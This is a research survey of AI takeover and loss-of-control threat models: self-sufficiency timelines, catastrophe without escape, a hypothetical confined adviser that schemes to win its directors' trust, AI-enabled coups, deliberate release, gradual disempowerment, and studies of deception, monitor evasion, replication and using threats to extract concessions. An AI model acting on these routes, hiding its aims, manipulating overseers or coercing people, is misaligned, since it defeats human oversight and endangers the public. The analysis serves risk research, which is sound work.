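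Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what the AIs can do. AIs might be able to run power stations through robots, but if people still ran the stations by hand and all died tomorrow, the AIs might not get the robots built in time. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate each part of the industry almost as soon as they can. In January 2026, she thought that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

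In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the automation of an industry into three milestones according to what would happen if all the people left.

| Milestone | If people left the industry |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would collapse, but the machines could keep producing something |
| Parity | Output would fall, but by less than if the AIs left |
| Supremacy | Output would rise, because people were only getting in the way |

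No major industry has reached adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters add a lot to the harvest, but they would stand idle if nobody could do any farm work. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can no longer help a computer win. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy, might reach parity a couple of years later, and could reach supremacy within another year. AI production, meaning everything from mines to chip factories to power plants, would take longer because someone has to install the AIs and build machines for them to operate.

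Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production, so a barely self-sufficient AI population could be slow, fragile and much weaker than humanity. It could survive human extinction but might be unable to cause it. Cotra argues that AIs and robots with the many physical skills needed for AI production supremacy would also outdo people in any contest with a measurable physical result, including war. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems would find it "trivial" to take over the world if they wanted to.

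That last step assumes every country would have handed its defence to machines. A government that refused would have a weaker army, but it might still have nuclear weapons under human control. Even so, this is the clearest description anyone has given of a point at which taking and keeping power would both be easy. Much would have to happen before that point, however, and an AI might be able to take over long before it.

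### How soon AIs could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra repeats her forecast that it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, expects it in about 50, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance it will never happen.

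Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and suspects that the robots are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. A robot would be a poor replacement for a person if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. Lee has also found, from reporting on robots, that they spread slowly even when they work. Six years after he visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to appear everywhere, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not widespread.

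How many robots AIs would need matters less than it may seem. Suppose companies make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double production every year. In ten years they will have made

10,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 10 million.

Cotra believes that millions of robots could support an AI civilisation of reasonable size, so ten years might be enough. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. At the same rate of growth, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, so the difference between their estimates accounts for only a few years of their disagreement. When the doubling starts and how long the robots last matter more. If every robot broke beyond repair after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

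A lack of knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this work, because automating it would be profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that very intelligent AIs might do without robots by inventing small self-replicating machines that borrow from biology. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some such technology, but suspects that it could take decades.

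Lee and Cotra agree on some of the evidence that would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and how capable they are. Lee would pay special attention to the robots' cost and ease of repair. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI industry and count how many people it needs each year, which would show how quickly AI was becoming independent.

### Whether an AI could rule people it still needed

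If Cotra is right, an AI might become independent of people in the 2030s, and if Lee is right, perhaps not until the 2070s. Until then, any AI that took power would have to rely on human workers. Lee treats this as a strong protection in an earlier essay in Understanding AI, under the heading "AI needs us more than we need it". If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that ran on it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI that can't replace all humans remains vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity.

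An AI that needs human maintainers has a good reason not to kill everyone, and RAND had this in mind when it made survival without them a condition for causing extinction. That need is a much weaker reason to think an AI couldn't rule. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects' work. A dictator whose soldiers and farmers all stopped work at once would soon fall, and dictators survive because their subjects seldom manage to do this. Cotra therefore considers it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep robust control while people still did key physical tasks.

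In the Asterisk debate, Lee accepts part of this. He agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, making all the important decisions and telling people what to do through cameras and earpieces. He doubts whether people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't. The two are fairly close on this point, though Cotra thinks an AI might be able to prevent people from refusing.

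How effectively people could refuse to work for an AI depends on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that supporting today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, but thinks it plausible that a much more automated industry could manage with thousands, who would do the odd jobs that robots couldn't. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher, because mines, telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces all over the world need people on site. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers around the world would have to govern something like a normal society, where people could organize strikes and sabotage. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra warns, it could coerce them or win them over. Each worker would be harder to replace, but the AI could watch them much more closely or reward them much better.

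A strike would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the strikers. People would be much more willing to switch off a data centre used only to answer questions than one that also controlled the water supply. Workers might not know that they were working for an AI, because it could employ them through companies that appeared to belong to people. Dependence on human labour would therefore restrain an AI most if people knew that it had taken power, could organise against it and could manage without it for a while.

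Any such restraint would be temporary if the AI could use its power to end its dependence. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a system that keeps people to do the work "for now", until it no longer needs them. Cotra suggests that AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would make the AIs self-sufficient. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* objects that people would notice an AI building ordinary robots on the scale required and attack before it had finished. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that is still hiding from governments, but an AI that already controlled them could build its robots openly.

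## Catastrophe and control without escape

Containment does not stop people from acting on a confined AI's advice or deciding to let it out. It looks like a complete defence because most stories about an AI gaining control of governments begin with an escape, even though an AI that already had that control would not need to hide.

A catastrophe, or a permanent loss of human power, could happen in at least five ways without any AI escaping. Someone could use an AI to kill people on a large scale, or to seize a government. A developer could release an AI or put it in charge of something important. A company could follow a confined AI's advice until the AI was in effect running the company. Or many AIs, all following their instructions, could gradually leave people with no say in how the world works.

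### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control themselves, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them. This may happen because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because people trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

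Escape is a form of active loss of control, which has received most of the attention. Uuk and colleagues left passive loss of control out of their review, so their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" applies only to AIs that seek power. They were rating the quality of the evidence, not estimating a probability.

Losing control of an AI need not be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that an AI could contribute to a catastrophe while people still controlled it, most obviously if those people wanted one.

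### Using an AI to cause mass harm

Suppose somebody wants to kill a large number of people but lacks some of the necessary knowledge or skill. The attacker bypasses the filters that block dangerous requests to an AI, gets the missing help from it, then obtains materials, does the physical work and strikes before anyone intervenes. The AI has to supply whatever knowledge or skill the attacker lacks, in a form the attacker can use. It doesn't need a goal or a plan, or even to recognise what its help is for.

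A sandbox would not stop the attacker, who receives the AI's answers through the same channel as every other customer. Filters and checks on customers might. The developer could also prevent misuse by letting nobody use the model, but that would rule out legitimate uses too.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* surveys disasters that people could cause with very powerful AI. Among weapons, Martin's main near-term worries are biological weapons and cyberattacks, because AI can help with them largely through software and they could spread to many more people. But Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, judging it highly severe and moderately plausible. Automated systems might misjudge an enemy's actions and escalate a crisis. The belief that whoever leads in AI will win everything might also drive governments to war, regardless of what the AI can do.

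Martin says these ratings are first impressions, and other researchers are also unsure. In a survey Martin draws on, researchers assigned about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and scenarios the survey had not listed. Their median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

An AI can make a catastrophe more likely even if it can do nothing by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to start a deadly pandemic and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 percent. An AI that made each of them ten times as likely to succeed would raise this to about 1 percent. Hong and colleagues estimated a much smaller increase for the models of 2025, but those models only answered novices' questions. One objection is that people have always misused tools, and nobody would say that a chemistry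 textbook has the capability to poison anyone, even though it can help a poisoner. This is a good reason to be careful about whether the capability belongs to the AI or to the person using it, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller.

The comparison with a textbook also becomes weaker as the AI does more. Unlike a textbook, an AI can notice a user's mistakes, and an agent might design the weapon, order the materials and direct the laboratory equipment. If the attacker only had to type one sentence and accept a delivery, it would be natural to say that the AI could cause a catastrophe.

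### Using an AI to seize power

A would-be dictator, like any ruler, depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people can disobey an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI systems to replace people who might refuse to take part. The group could be a president who already commands a largely automated army, or the heads of an AI company who secretly train their models to be loyal to them and then sell the models to the armed forces. The AI would have to obey the group, and fight, police, spy and administer well enough to replace those people. It wouldn't need to seek power or get past limits on its access, because the group would have put it where they wanted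 it.

Martin considers an AI-enabled world dictatorship not very plausible. Totalitarian states are rare, and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. A coup would also give the plotters only one country. Other countries would have their own armies and AIs, so the plotters would still need a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

The rarity of such states is not very reassuring, because it is partly the need for human cooperation that has restrained dictators, and AI might remove that need. The point about other countries is harder to answer, because even plotters who had seized the leading country in AI would have to overcome states with nuclear weapons.

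An AI that could take over a country for its owners might also be able to take it over for itself. The coup plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and administration just when they had few people left to monitor it. If the AI were misaligned, they would already have removed much of the human opposition to an AI takeover. A coup carried out by an automated army would therefore be strong evidence of what the AI itself could do, even if it had been obedient. A coup in which the AI only helped to write the plan would be much weaker evidence.

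### Letting an AI out on purpose

Containment depends on someone wanting to keep the AI contained. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that one group's success in confining its AI may do little good if another group later builds one and deliberately releases it. Sotala's 2018 post lists five reasons why people might release an AI or even put one in charge of a major corporation.

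Companies might let an AI act without human approval for profit or to keep up with competitors, since a company whose AI can act at once may beat one whose AI has to wait for a person to approve each step. Criminals and terrorists might release an AI to do harm. Others might release one on principle, because they think it wrong to confine an intelligent being or believe that AI ought to replace us. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks that "we should not resist succession". Developers might also be confident that their AI is harmless because it seems too weak to do damage or seems to have good values. People in desperate circumstances, such as someone close to death, might feel they have little to lose.

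With many developers, even a small chance of release adds up. If 20 developers each had a 95 percent chance of keeping their AI confined for a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would do so is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

At least one AI would probably be free by the end of the year. This would matter only if that AI was dangerous. The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently, when in reality they watch and copy each other. But it still shows why even the most careful developer can't keep every AI contained.

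A released AI wouldn't need most of the skills for a lasting escape, but it would still need whatever abilities a catastrophe or takeover requires.

People who let an AI out can usually reverse the decision, because they know where it is running and can withdraw its permissions or cut off its money. This is a good safeguard for today's models, since METR found in early 2026 that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment going against a determined effort to end it. But some releases are irreversible. Nobody can recall the weights of an open-weight model once other people have copied them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a single person with a sufficiently capable system might also be able to give up control permanently by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. And if an AI had run a large company for years, the people with the authority to switch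 it off might have the most to lose by doing so.

### An adviser with no network access

An AI could also gain power without anyone letting it out. Suppose a shipping company keeps an AI in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. Every Monday an employee brings in the company's latest figures on a drive. The AI prints a list of recommendations, which the employee takes to six directors, who vote on each item. The AI can't send messages or spend money, and it sees only what the company chooses to show it.

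In the first year, the directors accept about half of the recommendations. The ones they accept make money, and several of the ones they reject turn out to have been good. By the third year, they accept every recommendation. They still vote every week, but nobody has voted no for months.

Each director has a sensible reason to go along with this. Say that overruling the AI earns a director one point of credit if the AI was wrong, but costs 20 points, roughly the value of the job, if it was right. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, overruling it is worthwhile only when

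p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20,

which means that p must be more than 20/21, or about 95 percent. A director who is 80 percent sure that a recommendation is bad will therefore still vote for it. If it fails, nobody will blame one director for a decision that all six supported.

So far, the AI may only be trying to help the company. Now suppose it is misaligned and is trying to increase its own influence. It recommends buying a port and then a bank, promoting managers who trust it, and selling its advice to other companies. It writes software for those customers, and the shipping company's engineers install it without fully understanding it. All this is profitable, so the directors approve it. In Sotala's version, the company is Google. Its strategic adviser nudges it into increasingly questionable actions until society can no longer stop it, while the adviser's code quietly sabotages other people's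 AI projects.

The technical limits on the adviser are intact. Its weights have never left the locked room, and a security inspector would find nothing wrong. But the most important organisational limit was the directors' judgement, and they have stopped using it. "Contained" is therefore no longer a good description of how far the AI's influence reaches.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the directors have lost control of the adviser. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The directors could switch the adviser off in ten seconds. They could also have engineers retrain it, though the engineers might need its help to do so. But the directors no longer notice when its recommendations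 serve some purpose other than theirs, so they can't reliably direct it and have probably lost control under this definition.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, which requires an AI to be outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The off switch is a clear path, so by this definition the directors haven't lost control yet. Stix and colleagues point out that the definition leaves it unclear whether control has been lost when people could regain it only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The directors would move towards that position as the company, its bank and its customers came to depend on the adviser.

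To do all this, the adviser would have to understand markets and people extremely well from one delivery of data a week. It would also need to plan years ahead, hide its aims and be useful enough to keep the directors' trust. It would not need to hack anything or copy itself, so it could be very poor at breaking out of a sandbox. But it could recommend that the company connect it to the internet, and the directors would agree. This wouldn't count as an escape, because they would have authorised it, but the AI would be just as free as if it had escaped. The adviser is therefore a better example of an AI that doesn't need to break out than of one that can't get out.

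A sceptic could fairly say that no real adviser would have such a good record. Luck plays a large part in business, and one expensive mistake might lead the directors to question the AI's advice. The AI would have no influence over regulators, courts or rival companies. And controlling a shipping company, even one with a port and a bank, is far short of controlling the world.

The adviser wouldn't have to be perfect, though, as long as the directors thought it was better than they were. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research on automation bias, which has found many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. A good record can also mislead, because two hundred sound recommendations about ships and warehouses are strong evidence that the AI understands those subjects, but weak evidence of what it will recommend when its aims conflict with the company's. The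 directors could test how careful they still were by having someone occasionally add a bad recommendation to the list and counting the votes against it.

The objection about scale is harder to answer, because it is much easier to imagine a confined adviser in control of a company than in control of the world. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. If the ministries, banks and armies of many countries all relied on copies of the same model, that model might have something close to global control without leaving its data centres. But the copies would have to pursue the same aims, and many institutions would have to stop checking them. Institutions that used a different model would also have advisers working against the copies.

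### Gradual change with no attack

The last route doesn't require any AI to seek power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" way is a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the "accumulative" way, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

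Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake and manipulative content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed much of the trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. A healthier society might have got through the blackouts, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

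A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let R₀ be the largest shock that society can absorb today, d the amount by which AI-driven disruptions reduce this each year, and r the amount that repairs and reforms restore. After t years, the largest shock that society can absorb is

R(t) = R₀ − (d − r) × t.

If R₀ is 100, d is 6 and r is 4, then after 30 years society can absorb a shock of at most 40, and a shock of 50 will bring it down. If r rises to 6, repairs keep up with the damage and society does not weaken.

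Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Martin considers general decay scenarios highly plausible but rates their severity as only low to moderate, because there is no obvious path from decay to existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

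Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its power permanently without any collapse. They say economies and governments now serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose much of that income. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to their citizens, much like some states that live on oil revenue today.

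People could lose control through competition, without any AI betraying them. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. People might end up rich but with little influence, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could use them more profitably. The AIs would have to do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, which is a very demanding requirement, but they wouldn't need any skill at deception, escape or war.

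Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to remedy this by taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, citizens' security would rest on the continued goodwill of a state that no longer depended on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts leave out politics. In each, the feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. But people who were losing their jobs and influence would notice, organise and resist. Jedlička borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. In the formula, r would rise as people saw the damage.

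This is the best objection to the gradual route, though it is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that people would have to resist through institutions that were losing their reasons to serve people, and that AI-driven policing could stop protests before they had any effect. But that reply applies mainly to the later stages. As long as the state still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they can put pressure on it, so resistance has a much better chance if it comes early. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe, and expects that fear or hope about very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before such an AI existed.

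### Whose capability is it?

If people lost their power in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe, an AI wouldn't necessarily have gained it. Durable global control needs a holder, and there might not be one. Millions of systems might be running companies and government offices, each doing a limited job, without any of them being able to decide where the world went next.

One way to tell whether a dangerous capability belongs to an AI or to the people around it is to imagine the same AI with different people. An AI that only answers questions about viruses will not start a pandemic unless an attacker uses its answers. An AI that advises a company's directors can only give advice unless they approve everything it proposes, although a sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to get careful directors to trust it. A freed AI that could defeat anyone who tried to stop it would be dangerous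 no matter who had let it out.

| Route | Who holds the dangerous capability | Kind of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | The attacker and the AI, in shares that vary | None, if the AI does as the attacker asks |
| Coup | The plotters, and also the AI if it does the fighting and governing | None for the plotters, though everyone else loses power |
| Deliberate release | The AI | Active, if the AI then resists people |
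| Confined adviser | The AI, if it can win people's trust and exploit it | Passive, then active if the AI pursues its own aims |
| Gradual change | Society as a whole | Passive |

Deliberate release, the scheming adviser and a coup by an automated army therefore bear most directly on what an AI must be able to do. They show that an AI could cause a catastrophe or take control without escaping, but they do not show that such an AI would be unable to escape. Mass harm is the most promising place to look for an AI that could help cause a catastrophe but could neither escape nor take over, provided that a willing human helper counts as one of the resources the AI may use. Gradual change is dangerous for a different reason. It does not require any single model to be able to take over, so testing models one at a time for that ability would probably miss the danger.

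## Whether one capability brings the others

One capability could bring another because having one without the other is logically impossible, or only because the two usually occur together. A single realistic counterexample refutes a claim of logical necessity, but it doesn't show that AIs would often have one capability without the other.

### What follows from global control

An AI with durable global control would almost certainly be able to cause a catastrophe. Its control would include power over armies, hospitals and the food supply, and it could kill ten million people just by stopping shipments of grain. The AI might never want to do this, but that is a matter of its propensity rather than its capability.

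A counterexample would need an AI that lost its power as soon as it tried to use that power for mass killing. One candidate is an AI that every government has trusted to settle its disputes for 50 years because its rulings have always been fair. The AI commands no soldiers, and everyone would refuse if it ordered a massacre. But it could still kill millions by deception, for instance by assuring governments that a contaminated vaccine was safe. To prevent that, people would have to check its important rulings and reject the bad ones, and if they could do so reliably, the AI would not have durable control.

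The counterexample works only if the AI's power is narrow. An AI with permanent authority over satellite launches might be unable to kill many people, but it wouldn't control the world's course either.

Control does not imply the ability to cause extinction, at least on RAND's account, in which causing extinction requires an AI that can operate without human maintainers. An AI that ruled through human workers could kill a great many of them and still depend on the rest.

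Whether control implies the ability to escape depends partly on what counts as an escape. An AI that everyone obeyed could tell an engineer to connect it to the internet, but that would be an authorised release. A clearer case of control without the ability to escape would be an AI that governments build to rule the world and seal in a guarded bunker. Officials everywhere obey only orders signed with a secret key, which is stored inside the machine and erased if anyone moves or opens the hardware. The AI governs, and its guards keep opponents away, but it would lose its authority if it were moved, and nobody would obey a copy running elsewhere. If its weights are locked in with the key, it can't send out a copy at all.

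It is possible, but contrived, for an AI to be capable of global takeover and not of escaping containment. Containment normally depends on operators who can enforce it, and nobody can enforce much against an AI with durable global control. Such an AI might lack the skills to break out of a well-guarded sandbox, but it would rarely need them.

### Escape or destruction without control

An AI that could cause a catastrophe might be unable to govern anything, just as an arsonist can burn down a town without being able to run it. One example is a question-answering model that helps an attacker start a pandemic, if the attacker counts as one of the model's resources.

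An AI might also cause a catastrophe without a malicious helper if its operators gave it dangerous access. Suppose a government relies on an AI to detect incoming missiles and launches its own missiles within minutes of a warning. The AI could start a nuclear war with one false alarm. It would need no skill at hacking or politics, because the government would already be acting on its warnings.

The ability to escape also doesn't imply either of the other capabilities. In the replication tests, fairly small models copied themselves between undefended machines, but nobody would expect those models to take over a country. Many copies of such models running on household devices might be hard to remove but too slow and unskilled to do much harm.

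Of the eight combinations of the three capabilities, only the two in which an AI could take over the world but could not cause a catastrophe seem impossible. The others are possible, though some may be rare. There are three main reasons to expect the capabilities to rise together: they draw on many of the same skills, an AI could use one to gain another, and automated AI research could improve all of them.

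### Shared skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities that could contribute to loss of control: agentic capabilities (such as planning and carrying out long tasks), deception, theory of mind (working out what people believe and want), situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own circumstances), evading oversight, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Most of these could help an AI with all three of causing catastrophic harm, escaping containment and taking over the world.

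| Skill | Causing a catastrophe | Escaping | Keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning long tasks | Carrying an attack through many steps | Keeping copies running and paid for | Running an economy and anticipating rivals |
| Deception and evading oversight | Hiding preparations | Hiding from investigators | Hiding its aims from allies |
| Persuasion and theory of mind | Recruiting helpers | Talking an employee into giving it access | Building coalitions |
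| Situational awareness | Judging when an attack could succeed | Knowing where it runs and who is watching | Knowing who could still switch it off |
| Replication | Attacking in many places at once | Surviving the loss of any one machine | Supplying a workforce |

The overlap is smaller than it looks in the table. Bengio and colleagues drew up their list, which they call non-exhaustive, with loss of control in mind, so it leaves out specialised abilities such as knowledge of virology. They cover biological weapons and cyberattacks in separate chapters. An AI that improved at everything in the table might still know too little biology to design a pathogen. A biology model might know a great deal about pathogens but be unable to plan.

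Experts disagree about which combination of skills loss of control would require, but Bengio and colleagues expect that an AI would have to use several of these skills together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this. That judgement dated quickly, because in July OpenAI's agents planned, shared out work and disguised commands for days. However, the agents never had to survive a determined effort to remove them.

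### What studies of the separate skills found

Of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues rated, five closely match items on the *International AI Safety Report*'s list: agency, strategic deception, situational awareness, persuasion and autonomous replication. The other three are closer to propensities. Goal misgeneralisation is pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how people score the AI's work, and self-preservation is resisting shutdown.

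The researchers chose 19 influential or relevant studies and made 25 assessments, because some studies covered several properties. For each assessment, three researchers independently judged whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world. They marked each answer "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence was weak if most marks were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". The researchers then considered how the ratings would change with stricter or more generous raters.

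| Property | Assessments | Rating | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
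| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The rating for situational awareness is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. Uuk and colleagues used a stricter standard, which partly explains the rating. They did not want to mistake memory for self-knowledge, since a model may recognise a well-known test because it saw the questions in training. The strongest study they reviewed also found that models failed at tasks requiring situational awareness, though those models are now old. Whether an AI recognises a test from memory or from self-knowledge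 may not matter much if it is trying to get past its overseers.

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight ratings into a single rating for loss of control, because nobody knows whether having all eight properties would be enough and "no validated model specifies how they combine". The properties might also depend on each other. For example, if an AI can't copy itself reliably without knowing where it is running, replication depends on situational awareness. Evidence about one is then evidence about the other, and rating them separately could make the danger seem larger or smaller than it is.

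A general factor may lie behind many of these skills. Uuk and colleagues cite one study in which scores for situational awareness rose moderately with scores on a broad test of knowledge, and another in which scores on many popular safety tests closely tracked models' general ability. We would expect these results if the dangerous skills improved together, but also if the tests were bad at separating them.

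*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model on misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and evading monitoring, then multiplying the three scores. A low score on any one keeps the product low. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a product of only 0.081.

Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on 29 tasks, then tested them in 400 simulated scenarios where they could pursue a harmful objective while another AI checked the record of their actions. A model failed if it achieved the objective and the checker missed it. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.84 with their average failure rates. Some correlation was to be expected, because the researchers built each scenario from the same three components as the score.

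GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in how well the two models evade monitoring. Models with similar overall capability can therefore differ in a skill that matters a great deal for staying hidden after an escape. However, fooling a monitor that reads a finished record is much easier than hiding from people who are actively searching.

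### Using one capability to gain another

An AI that sought power as a means to its other goals would try to use each capability to gain the next. After escaping, it would have time to prepare out of its developer's sight. It could earn or steal money and hire people who did not know whom they were working for, which might give it the means to cause a catastrophe. If it could credibly threaten to release a pathogen, it might demand more computers or a promise that nobody would shut it down, and each concession would strengthen its position in the next negotiation.

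Threats have limits, though. Several nuclear powers could each kill many millions of people, but none rules the world. A government has reason to give in only if it believes that the AI will attack if refused and hold back if obeyed. Making a threat would also reveal how dangerous the AI was, and a government that had given in once would start looking for the AI's servers. Blackmail might win the AI a concession, but to stay in control it would have to keep winning concessions from people who were trying to free themselves from it.

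Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI has a 20 percent chance of acquiring a weapon of mass destruction, and that an AI with such a weapon has a 10 percent chance of turning it into durable control. Its chance of gaining control by this route is

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

or 2 percent. That is far more than it would have in a secure sandbox, but it still means that the great majority of escapes would not end in control.

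Using one capability can also make another harder to gain. A developer that discovers an escape can close the route and watch its other models more closely. An AI that crippled the power grid might lose the computers it needed to govern.

### Automated AI research

AI companies are increasingly using AI to build better AI, which could raise all three capabilities at once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but it cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

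METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to shorten their forecasts sharply. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

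What happens after that depends on a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages: better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more research effort produces better models. If each improvement led to another 80 percent as large, the gains would shrink and add up to five times the first. If each led to another 110 percent as large, the gains would keep growing.

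The middle stage is the most doubtful, because research takes experiments as well as ideas, and a company with a million AI researchers might not have enough computing power to run all their experiments. Davidson thinks that the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of this objection, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

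Automated research might not improve the three capabilities evenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Hacking offers similarly quick feedback, but governing does not. Automated research might therefore improve the skills for escape faster than the skills for control at first, widening the gap before closing it.

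An AI that does AI research could also spread a harmful propensity. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) considers a highly capable AI researcher that schemes (covertly pursues its own goals) and passes its misalignment on to its successors. The successors might share the same hidden goals but have different capabilities, so one that could escape might work with another that could design weapons, even if neither could do both.

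### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose that a future system has a 0.3 probability of having each of the three capabilities. If the capabilities are independent, the probability that it has all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

and the probability that it has at least one is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657.

If they are perfectly correlated, the system has either all three or none, so both probabilities are 0.3.

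| | All three | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.657 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.3 | 0.3 |

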